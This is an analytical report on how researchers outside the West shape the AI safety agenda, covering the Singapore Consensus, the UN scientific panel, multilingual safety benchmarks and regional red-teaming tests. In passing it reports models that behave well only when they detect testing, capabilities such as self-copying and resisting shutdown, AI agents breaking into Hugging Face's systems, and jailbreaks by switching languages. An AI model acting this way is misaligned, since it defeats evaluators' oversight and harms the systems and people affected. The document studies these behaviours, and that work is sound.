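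In 2025, the Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI. In 2026, they included two people from CAICT and four from Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. No Indian institution was on the 2025 list, but the 2026 contributors included Abhishek Aggarwal of India's IT ministry and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research group.

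The writers also changed the list of problems. The next table compares the two editions and names any contributor whose own work might explain a change.

| Change in 2026 | Position in 2025 | Possible link to a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience becomes a fourth area | Part of control | None; the *International AI Safety Report* has a chapter on it |
| Models that recognise tests become a research problem | A remark in a paragraph on the theory of AI agents | Pan Xudong, Fudan University |
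| Safety benchmarks in many languages | No such task | Zhang Wenxuan, Singapore University of Technology and Design |
| Open-weight models get their own section | A paragraph on tampering | Stephen Casper, Harvard; Oskar Galeev, Concordia AI |
| Safe interaction between AI agents gets its own section | A paragraph on testing | Tan Zhi Xuan, National University of Singapore |
| Protection against copying by distillation disappears | A paragraph of its own | None |

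Societal resilience means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that nobody prevented, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say they made it a separate area because incidents had increased. This was the only change to the top level of the classification, and it brought the classification closer to that of the *International AI Safety Report*. Such borrowing is easy because some of the same people worked on both documents. Casper and Ng wrote for both, and Mindermann advised Bengio on planning the report.

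The best evidence of Chinese influence concerns models that notice when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only during tests, the results don't show how it behaves the rest of the time. In 2025 Song and colleagues mentioned the behaviour once and credited Anthropic. The 2026 edition has a paragraph on how to deal with it, which cites *Evaluation Faking*, a study whose authors include an "X. Pan", almost certainly Pan Xudong. The paragraph also adopts the study's description of the problem as an "observer effect".

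In the new passage on loss of control, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that researchers can make this risk more concrete by measuring abilities that would have to come first, such as copying oneself or resisting shutdown. They cite seven studies, at least three of which seem to be by Pan and colleagues at Fudan. The 2025 section on this subject cited no work from Fudan. Britain's AI Security Institute and Palisade Research, an American group, produced other studies on the list, so Fudan was one of several groups measuring these abilities. The Fudan group may have helped to make the problem measurable, which would be a case of reframing.

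Pan could have proposed these passages, or a lead writer could have found the papers without him. Matching a contributor's name to a cited author doesn't show which happened. The writers would probably have covered evaluation awareness even if nobody from Fudan had come to Singapore, because the problem had already come up elsewhere. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, had found that a Claude model often remarked that it was being tested, so often that the tests could not provide reliable evidence about its alignment.

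The call for multilingual benchmarks more clearly reflects a problem that researchers in Asia are well placed to notice. The writers cite a 2024 study, apparently co-written by Zhang Wenxuan, of how users can bypass a model's safeguards by switching languages. The 2025 text mentioned the internet's many languages only as a difficulty in cleaning training data. However, multilingual testing is just one line in a list of four tasks, and the writers give it no priority over the others.

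Tan Zhi Xuan's case shows that a researcher's current workplace can be a misleading guide to where their research was done. The new section on interaction between agents cites a paper that Tan, who now works in Singapore, co-wrote while at MIT. The section on open-weight models relies heavily on publications by Casper. Concordia AI was also interested in that subject and, according to AI Safety in China, had organised a workshop on it earlier in the year with Casper and another of the *International AI Safety Report*'s writers. An American and a Chinese organisation seem to have promoted the same problem together.

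The 2026 edition also drops Song and colleagues' call for methods to prevent unwanted distillation. Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, which lets a company imitate a competitor's model cheaply. Chinese participants may have objected to the task because preventing distillation protects whoever is ahead. But the writers also dropped headings on model editing and on the theory of systems that accept correction, so they may simply have been shortening the text.

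Chinese organisations had a larger role in drafting the 2026 edition, but it no longer cites either of the two Chinese-led agendas, the Peking University survey and Zeng's papers. Its section on resilience still covers how institutions should adapt to autonomous agents, but cites other people's work. The writers now name only one earlier agenda they drew on, the *International AI Safety Report*.

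Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say that they drafted the text in English, that some parts of the world had no contributors, and that not all contributors agree on which problems should come first. They add that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and so have no part in the discussion.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the most deliberately balanced membership of the three bodies. The UN General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve in a personal capacity. The selection must balance regions and sexes, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the panel must include at least 20 nationalities.

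The rule is based on nationality, not place of work, so a Chinese researcher at Stanford would take one of China's two places on the panel. The panel's two chairs, Bengio from Canada and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa from the Philippines, also come from different groups of countries. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on Singapore's steering committee as well, so he has a leading role in all three bodies.

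China has two members, the most any country can have. The Assembly approved them with the other members in February 2026. AI Safety in China describes both as focused on applications, capacity-building and institutions. Song Haitao heads the AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and runs a centre in Shanghai for industrial AI under a UN agency. He has worked on national standards for robots and other embodied AI, and he wants the Global South to have more say in governance. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that a provincial government set up. In 2024 he signed a declaration calling for global cooperation on AI safety risks, and he has argued that discussions of risk should include countries' opportunities to develop.

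Neither Song nor Wang contributed to either edition of the Singapore Consensus. The scientists who represent China there, such as Yao and Xue, mostly share their Western colleagues' interest in frontier risks. Song and Wang are more likely to ask who can build and use AI, a question that many governments in the UN also want to discuss.

The panel's classification is correspondingly broad. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, including health, education and agriculture, economic effects, the environment, human rights and democracy, and culture and child safety. These could cover several subjects that the *International AI Safety Report* dropped in 2026. If this division of labour lasts, a mostly Western team will define the frontier risks, and a panel with members from every region will handle most of the rest.

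So far the division is not strict. The panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, was on loss of control. It examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said researchers had long warned of these three conditions. A body with members from all regions thus devoted its first detailed study to one of the field's oldest problems and described it in familiar terms. Bengio's influence may explain the choice, but the incident explains it at least as well, since any panel on AI would have had reason to study it.

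In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke argues that governments need assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The panel's limits on nationality make it more acceptable to those countries, but they can also exclude a third strong candidate from China or the United States.

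### Do broad panels only endorse?

A cynic could conclude from these counts that a small, mostly Western group writes the text and a long list of countries makes it look global. This description fits the *International AI Safety Report* best, because its panel comments late and has no vote.

Nominees still have some influence. The report's authority depends partly on the governments behind it, so the chair has good reason to avoid a public quarrel with one of their experts. A nominee can use this to get a claim they object to corrected or softened. Adding a problem that the writers have not considered is harder, because someone on the writing team has to agree to research it and write the section.

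The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members over the objection of the United States, which called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence".

Later editions provide better evidence against the cynical reading, at least in Singapore. Between 2025 and 2026, non-Western membership of the committee rose from three of eight to eight of fourteen, a lead writer came from a Chinese organisation, and problems that researchers in Shanghai and Singapore had studied got more space. But a new edition can also narrow the agenda, as the *International AI Safety Report* did when it dropped privacy and bias. New editions help non-Western researchers mainly when those researchers take part in the drafting.

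The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. If the organisers in Singapore did the same, readers could check whether Pan asked for the paragraph on evaluation awareness and whether anyone objected to the one on distillation. They could also see which proposals from India's IT ministry or CAICT the lead writers rejected, and why.

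## Research problems raised in Africa, India, Latin America and the rest of Asia

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has only one line calling for safety benchmarks in many languages, but researchers in Asia and Africa have done far more work on the subject. They found that a chatbot's safeguards often work less well in Bengali or Kiswahili than in English, and that tests translated from English miss dangers that exist only in some places. Researchers outside China and the West have also raised problems that many people would classify as ethics or development issues, such as caste prejudice, dependence on foreign companies and a shortage of computing power.

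### Who noticed that safeguards weaken outside English

Three groups reported the problem within about ten days in October 2023. One worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Chinese company Tencent, one at Alibaba's research arm and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and one at Brown University in the United States.

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduces what the Hong Kong group calls the first multilingual safety benchmark. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. Thirteen of its 14 types of danger come from a Chinese-language test and the other from an English one. Professional translators corrected machine translations of the prompts, and ChatGPT judged most of the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in six of the languages.

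| Language | Average of the models tested | ChatGPT alone |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 13.7% | 8.5% |
| Chinese | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Japanese | 29.9% | 21.0% |
| Hindi | 33.8% | 18.3% |
| Bengali | 47.0% | 37.4% |

The models are long out of date, and the Bengali average covers three of them instead of four. Wang and colleagues link the gap to training data. Chinese, for example, made up only 0.13% of the text Meta used to train Llama 2.

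To make the languages comparable, Wang and colleagues removed prompts specific to China. One asked how to improve the "quality" of migrants in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou to reduce crime. A model that readily answers this may be endorsing a prejudice that matters a great deal in those cities. Removing the prompt made the comparison cleaner, but the test no longer covered a harm that an English test would never have included.

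Two of the three groups worked in Asia, so Asian researchers were among the first to state the problem. Because three papers appeared within ten days, however, the field would have learned of the weakness even if any one group had studied something else.

### Dangers that a translated test leaves out

Researchers took up African languages later. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records and found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. Seven of the 12 authors list an African affiliation, and four of those work at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon.

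One study in the review tested an open-weight OpenAI model in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. The model described toxic local products as safe for people. Even a perfect Hausa translation of an American list of household poisons might not reveal this danger, because the list might not include those products.

Lemofouet and colleagues also question what counts as normal use. People in much of Africa mix languages in everyday conversation, but researchers elsewhere have mostly treated messages that do this as suspicious. A filter that blocked such messages would shut out honest users.

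Adapting a model to a new language can weaken its safeguards, as can the other retraining that the Peking University group studied. This matters especially in Africa, where developers mostly adapt models that companies elsewhere have built.

Most of the field's material is still in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls multilingual safety "massively underrepresented" as a research domain.

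### Singapore's regional red-teaming exercise

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to test four language models for prejudice. The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, helped run the exercise.

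According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first met online to identify the prejudices that mattered most in their own countries, using an American benchmark as one starting point. In Singapore, they questioned the models in English and a regional language. They had to behave like ordinary users, not attackers, and scored more points if they needed fewer prompts.

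One participant asked for a dialogue among three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and told the model to choose suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. These choices match racial stereotypes in Singapore that a reviewer in California might not recognise.

Annotators accepted 49.2% of the English answers that participants had flagged as biased (408 of 829) and 67.2% of those in regional languages (927 of 1,380). IMDA found that the models did significantly worse in each regional language than in English, except for Mandarin and Hindi.

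These figures are weak evidence of a gap between languages. They are shares of only the answers that participants flagged, and people may write more revealing questions in their own language. The judges also differed, since people linked to IMDA scored the English answers while annotators from each country scored the others. The exercise is better evidence that ordinary questions can produce biased answers, because 86.1% of the accepted cases took a single prompt.

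It also shows how hard it is to fit a local problem into an existing scheme. The Indian participants, whose partner institution was the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, named caste as a priority. IMDA's summary table has columns for nine kinds of prejudice, but caste appears only in a footnote.

The next edition tested whether AI applications leak data, a subject closer to the usual safety agenda. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries.

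### Joint tests by government institutes

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then led two tests of language models with other members of the network of government institutes that formed in 2024 without China. Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part in both. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of chatbots, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of AI agents.

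| | Chatbots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English and nine others | English and eight others |
| Material | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Average share of safe results, by model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| English against other languages | Others usually slightly worse, within about 10–15% | English slightly ahead overall, with no consistent pattern |
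| Disagreement between AI and human judges | Up to 18.9% | 15–41%, depending on judge and language |

The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts for the chatbot test. Its results are less alarming than those of Wang and colleagues, though the models and questions differ too much for a direct comparison. On privacy, both models even did worse in English than in other languages, trailing the best language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The models were weakest on prompts that tried to get round their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts.

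No institute from India or Latin America took part in either test. Both tests covered Telugu, and the agent test added Hindi, but no Indian institute helped decide what counted as a safe answer. Where the judging institute is based can affect what a prompt tests. For Cantonese, Canada's institute translated the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

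Besides translating, Kenyan testers wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test, including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools the agents needed for them. Most of the other tasks came from public English-language benchmarks. Ten tasks are too few to set a research agenda, but writing them let the Kenyan testers decide what realistic fraud looks like.

Singapore contributed a common procedure, with shared instructions for annotators and human checks on the AI judge. Eight other participants used it, which is good evidence of reframing.

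The work has also reached American companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, cites the chatbot test in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Forum's concern there is that attackers could exploit the weakness, whereas Lemofouet and colleagues are concerned largely that people who speak Hausa or Amharic get less protection.

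The two framings call for different solutions. A company worried only about attackers could have its model refuse to answer in any language it has not tested. That would close the gap but leave millions of people without the service. A company that wanted to protect Hausa speakers would have to make the model safe in Hausa.

### The decolonial and Indian critiques

Two earlier papers explain why a test designed in one country may fail people in another. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of DeepMind in London and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford wrote *Decolonial AI* in 2020. They start from the idea of coloniality, meaning that relations of power from colonial times can outlast colonial rule. AI can extend these relations in three ways:

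- *Algorithmic oppression* occurs when automated decisions favour one social group at the expense of another, as when the police rely on biased predictions.
- *Algorithmic exploitation* includes badly paid data labelling and the testing of unfinished systems on people with little legal protection. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections.
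- *Algorithmic dispossession* occurs when rules concentrate power and assets in a few hands, for instance because a small number of rich countries write them.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac want developers to question the assumptions built into their systems and to learn from the people those systems affect, instead of only teaching them. They also apply this to alignment, asking whose values a system should follow.

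The theory is more useful for deciding where to look for harm than for measuring it. It also explains some cases less well, such as an African government's use of facial recognition against its own opposition, because local rulers chose the targets even though foreign companies may have supplied the cameras.

In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and four colleagues at Google argued, based partly on interviews with 36 researchers and activists, that a model could pass a standard fairness test and still treat people in India unjustly. Fairness methods usually compare a model's errors across groups. This assumes that the data represent everyone, that the groups are the relevant ones and that people can challenge a bad decision. But in India, about half the population had no internet access, caste and religion often mattered more than race, and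 few people had any way to appeal.

Sambasivan and colleagues also found that datasets assume one person per record, although many Indian women borrow phones from men in their families. The invented researcher in Dhaka who defined "household leakage" noticed the same assumption in a privacy test. Sambasivan and colleagues' finding was about fairness and appeared at a fairness conference, where few safety researchers would have seen it.

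Mohamed comes from South Africa and co-founded a large African machine learning conference, and Sambasivan had long studied technology use in India, but their employers were in London and California. A count by affiliation would therefore credit their two papers, the best-known statements of African and Indian concerns, to Britain and the United States.

### Safety groups in Africa, India and Latin America since 2025

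Researchers based in these regions have since published their own agendas and tests. The most comprehensive is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). About 20 of the 25 authors worked at African institutions, including the University of Cape Town and a science university in Ghana. They define AI safety to include social, economic and environmental harm from frontier models as well as technical failures.

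Their list of risks includes AI-altered recordings that inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and police use of facial recognition in Uganda. They worry that power cuts could interrupt an AI system in the middle of a diagnosis, a kind of failure that is rare in San Francisco laboratories. They also warn about dependence on foreign cloud providers.

Segun and colleagues organised this material under the three risk categories of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, so problems raised by African authors appear under headings chosen by a mostly Western team. This made the agenda easier for other safety researchers to recognise, but later editions of the report could drop problems that concern Segun and colleagues, as the next edition did with bias and privacy.

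*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the African states with available data. It names Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as the few with meaningful activity. It calls for an African AI safety institute, benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, public education, a yearly African Union forum and policies that protect the human rights of the most vulnerable.

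Other African groups work on both local and imported questions. University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists ethnographic studies of gender-based violence involving AI, tools to detect disinformation in African languages, and more computing power for safety research. ILINA, a programme in Nairobi, offers fellowships for projects that help African policymakers govern AI "in ways aligned with AI safety objectives". Its fellows can contribute new evidence from Africa, but those objectives predate their work.

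Researchers at IIT Madras in India and an American colleague published IndiCASA in 2025. It contains 2,575 sentences for measuring stereotypes about caste, gender, religion, disability and economic status. Every model they tested showed some bias. Religious bias was generally lower, which they attribute to earlier work on it around the world. Developers outside India have not given caste comparable attention.

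One of the IndiCASA researchers, Balaraman Ravindran, also chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025. The guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI but call for an assessment framework based on evidence of harm in India, which gives more weight to harms that have already happened there. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over restraint".

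HESEIA (2025) came from two Argentine organisations, the National University of Córdoba and the digital rights group Fundación Vía Libre. It involved 370 secondary-school teachers and 5,370 students from 189 Latin American schools. The teachers wrote pairs of sentences to capture stereotypes they knew from their subjects and communities. The resulting 46,499 sentences contained more stereotypes that language models failed to recognise than earlier datasets did. People who might suffer the harm helped to define it, whereas most safety benchmarks begin with a researchers' list.

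### Is capacity-building a safety problem?

Many governments treat capacity-building as the most urgent question about AI. It means giving countries the skills, computing power and institutions to develop, test and govern AI. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the United Nations consulted governments and others for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

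The split was between governments and everyone else, not between poor and rich countries. A Kenyan charity and a Kenyan minister may have ranked the two aims differently. The groups may have meant different things by "safety". Ranking also forces a choice between aims that can overlap. For example, a laboratory that tests chatbots in Kiswahili serves both.

Safety was also one of several topics at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, whereas the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park, had been about safety. The seven official themes in New Delhi were "safe and trusted AI", skills, inclusion, science, efficiency, access to AI resources and economic development.

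Ministers and officials also discussed frontier safety outside the main programme, in a session on what countries without frontier laboratories can do, summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that small states cannot set the rules for systems built elsewhere but can invest in testing and turn scientific findings into policy. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described a new AI safety network for Southeast Asia and warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted developing countries to get help building safety into their systems from the start.

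The organiser, AI Safety Connect, said its purpose was to encourage "global majority engagement into frontier AI safety". The phrase implies that most of the world would join an agenda others have already written. The ministers came closer to changing that agenda when they emphasised agencies and testing, because they were asking who could apply a safety standard.

Some capacity-building can reasonably be treated as safety work. Judging an answer in Telugu requires people who know both the language and the local dangers, and the Cantonese case shows what can go wrong when another country's institute does the judging instead. The United Nations' scientific panel also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel attributes the AI divide to unequal capacity to influence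 the technology's development as well as unequal access.

The argument does not extend to everything governments call capacity. Training 10,000 civil servants to use chatbots may be worthwhile, but it can expose more people to a faulty system. Money for building models adds capability, with or without safeguards. It would help if consultations had separate questions about the capacity to test and govern AI and the capacity to build and use it.

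In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examine the argument that safety is a luxury poor countries can postpone. According to this argument, governments short of teachers, hospitals and electricity have little capacity to spare, so it is rational for them to put uncertain or distant risks second. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already present in Africa. They add that technology companies, which influence what governments prioritise, are partly responsible for the apparent choice between safety and opportunity.

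The first reply is convincing for harms that people can already see. It is a weaker argument for a health ministry to spend money on loss of control, and African governments seem to agree. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 official speeches and statements, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. Every strategy strongly emphasised development. Discussion of safety mostly covered disinformation, privacy, bias, cyberattacks and jobs, with little on concentrated power or the risks of increasingly capable systems.

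### Whether these problems count as safety

At the opening in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that safety would travel with the technology once countries aligned how they test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a think tank, and helps draft Kenya's AI policy.

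A stronger version of the complaint is that problems from these regions are labelled "ethics" or "development" and so never count as safety. The evidence supports this for some problems. The 2026 LessWrong count of safety papers, which treats fairness as separate from safety, would exclude IndiCASA and HESEIA, while the Emerging Technology Observatory might include both.

Multilingual safety is a clear counterexample, since government institutes test for it, companies have taken it up, and the Singapore Consensus lists it. It had an advantage over caste or dependence on foreign suppliers because researchers could measure it with a benchmark, it concerned the same language models that Western laboratories were studying, and gaps in it could help attackers.

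Defenders of a narrower field can reply that it needs limits. If AI safety included every bad effect of AI on society, the term would no longer help a funder decide which of 50 proposals to support. Economists already study jobs, and development banks already pay for power stations. Far fewer people study how AI systems might escape human control, and a broader definition could draw money away from their work.

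This reply justifies having a boundary, but it does not show that the current one is in the right place. Cybersecurity also has its own profession, yet AI safety researchers study AI-assisted cyberattacks. A fairer rule would count a problem as AI safety if an AI system causes serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, wherever the victims live. The table applies this rule to six problems.

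| Problem | Raised by | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous products described as safe in Hausa | A study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues | Yes, as a malfunction |
| AI-made falsehoods that inflame ethnic conflict | Segun and colleagues | Yes, as misuse |
| Caste stereotypes | Indian participants in Singapore's exercise | Yes, if the model helps to decide who gets a job or a loan; a single offensive sentence usually does too little harm |
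| Power cuts during an AI diagnosis | Segun and colleagues | Yes, if the system fails in a way that endangers patients |
| Loss of entry-level jobs | Segun and colleagues | No, since it can happen when AI works as intended |
| Shortage of computing power | University of Cape Town, among others | No, though it can prevent people from finding other harms |

Under this rule the field would gain some problems from Africa and India without expanding to cover all of economic development. It would also lose some Western work on mild stereotypes. Failures in unfamiliar settings may be useful to researchers everywhere, because they can expose weaknesses that a model has in any country but that familiar tests miss. Such failures are examples of distributional shift, a long-standing research problem, in which the unfamiliar setting is use by Hausa speakers rather than a factory floor.

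These regions have no common agenda. Singapore is rich and leads international tests, and South Korea and Japan have companies that build their own language models. Indian researchers can study caste in a country with over a billion potential users, whom foreign developers want to reach. African governments also differ from one another. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in the strategies of Nigeria and Morocco but low in those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well, but its leaders' speeches scored low.

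China differs from all of these regions because its companies build frontier models, which its researchers can test and its regulators can restrict. Many African researchers see China as one of the foreign powers whose technology creates the risk. Segun and colleagues discuss both Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. They ask whose interests the systems in such projects will serve.

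## Exclusion, domestic limits and disagreement as causes of a marginal position

Researchers in China write many papers on AI safety, yet the field works mostly on problems that people in the United States and Britain stated first. One possible reason is that the people who run the field's venues exclude Chinese researchers. Another is that money, jobs and rules in China limit the work they can do. A third is that they disagree with the field about which problems matter and work on something else.

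### How to tell the explanations apart

Exclusion, domestic limits and disagreement can each lead to a researcher's absence. Suppose researchers at a workshop in Berkeley draw up a list of open problems, and nobody from Chengdu attends. An American consulate may have refused a Chengdu researcher a visa, the researcher's university may give no credit for such a trip, or the researcher may have read the programme and thought it misguided. The attendance list alone would not show which of these was the reason.

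| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Similar work gets less attention when it comes from China, and influence grows soon after a barrier falls | Chinese researchers publish in the main venues in large numbers but still work on other people's problems |
| Domestic limits | Researchers propose new problems once they have a salary and the freedom to choose, at home or abroad | Well-funded groups in China propose no more new problems than poor ones |
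| Disagreement | Researchers with money and access still choose other problems, and give reasons | Researchers use the field's terms and tests even when they are free not to |

The best evidence for why these researchers are marginal comes from changes such as the lapse of a visa rule or a new grant programme. Without such changes, the evidence has to come from individual episodes, interviews and counts of AI research in general.

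### Language, visas and forums

Writing in English takes a researcher in Wuhan longer than one in Oxford, and the disadvantage is probably greater for arguments than for results. Readers can understand a table of test scores even when the prose around it is clumsy, but they may not be persuaded by a clumsily written argument that the field has misunderstood privacy.

NeurIPS has a separate track for such arguments, called position papers. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that a program for detecting AI-written text gave 273 of 969 papers (28.2%) its highest score, which indicates substantial use of AI in many parts of the paper. An author who wrote in Chinese and had a model translate the text might score as high as one who had a model come up with the argument. The scores do not show how many of the 273 papers were translations, so the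 screening is only a possible barrier for researchers who write in Chinese.

Language probably also affects which researchers Western readers hear about. Logogram profiled Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because they had spoken up about AI risk but received less Western coverage than some others. Huang and Zhou head the main state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, so even very senior people can be little known abroad.

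Visas and fear of investigation keep researchers physically apart. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes the lasting effects of the China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that came to target mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. A professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Ren Mengye of New York University said people worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university.

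These obstacles could matter especially for the Berkeley fellowships through which many people enter AI safety, but it is unclear how many Chinese applicants the programmes lose as a result.

On the forums, ideas travel mainly from English into Chinese. In October 2026, *On Social Reality in China*, by the Chinese-American writer alkjash (2026), praised several projects that spread AI safety and rationalist ideas in China, and described the task as solving "the messaging problem". That phrase implies that the message is already finished. Translating the field's arguments into Chinese makes them available to readers in China, but it adds no new arguments to the field.

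In 2023 an observer in China judged that the country's AI safety forums mostly repeated or translated Western concepts. Most of the posts were in English, and most of the participants were expatriates or people outside China. The observer knew of only one group doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for it personally.

This was out of date within months as a description of Chinese research. Peking University published its survey of alignment and the Safe RLHF paper that October, and Chinese research has grown rapidly since, much of it at universities. The observer may still have been right about the forums, because the growth happened elsewhere. Chinese researchers could evidently produce technical work without the forums, but they may have needed them more to influence the agenda, since much of the field's vocabulary developed there.

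### Co-authorship and citations

Chinese and American researchers write together less than one would expect from the amount they publish. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) analysed almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Large countries share more papers simply because they write more, so the study compared each pair's joint papers with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates. In 2021, for example, France shared 198 papers with Italy, about 5% of Italy's collaborations, and 52 with Tunisia, almost 15% of Tunisia's.

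By this measure, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries between 2017 and 2021 and China with 17, but they had no such tie with each other. Joint papers and citations between the two had increased since 2000, though more slowly than expected. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. Chinese researchers thus had relatively weak links to the United States and Britain, where most of the AI safety agenda originated. But the data cover all of AI and end before most Chinese work on frontier safety began.

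The timing suggests that recent politics did not start the separation. Gallo and colleagues find the gap widening from the 2000s, long before the China Initiative began in 2018. As Chinese universities grew, researchers may simply have found more good partners at home. Politics may have made matters worse later. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that partnership between the two countries in AI peaked in 2019. Across all sciences, only 20% of papers from China in 2023 had a foreign co-author, the lowest share in a decade, according to data in Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?*

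In an analysis for *Wired*, the journalist Will Knight found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 (2.7%) involved both American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) the year before. Meta's language model Llama featured in 106 Chinese papers, which suggests that researchers in the two countries share tools more easily than they write papers together.

Chinese researchers present many papers at the conferences, so the small number of joint papers does not mean that they are kept out. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented, and that Tsinghua had replaced Google as the top contributor. They name Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three places where cutting-edge AI research increasingly takes shape. Some Chinese institutions also have a say in how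 the conference is run. In 2026, one of the chairs of the track on evaluations and datasets, where new tests gain recognition, came from the Chinese company Ant Group.

### Money and posts for independent researchers

*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, so the country does not lack talent. Their role in defining AI safety problems depends on whether anyone pays them to decide what the field should study.

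Nick Corvino argued in a ChinaTalk essay of October 2026 that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for, EconoTimes reports. Companies that sell safety services depend on customers who pay for answers to the customers' own questions. That leaves universities, state laboratories and large companies as the main employers.

Chinese philanthropy is large enough to change this. Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. Companies gave more than three-quarters of the total. The figures do not show how much reached AI safety, let alone independent researchers, so Corvino's claim rests on knowledge of the field rather than on financial records.

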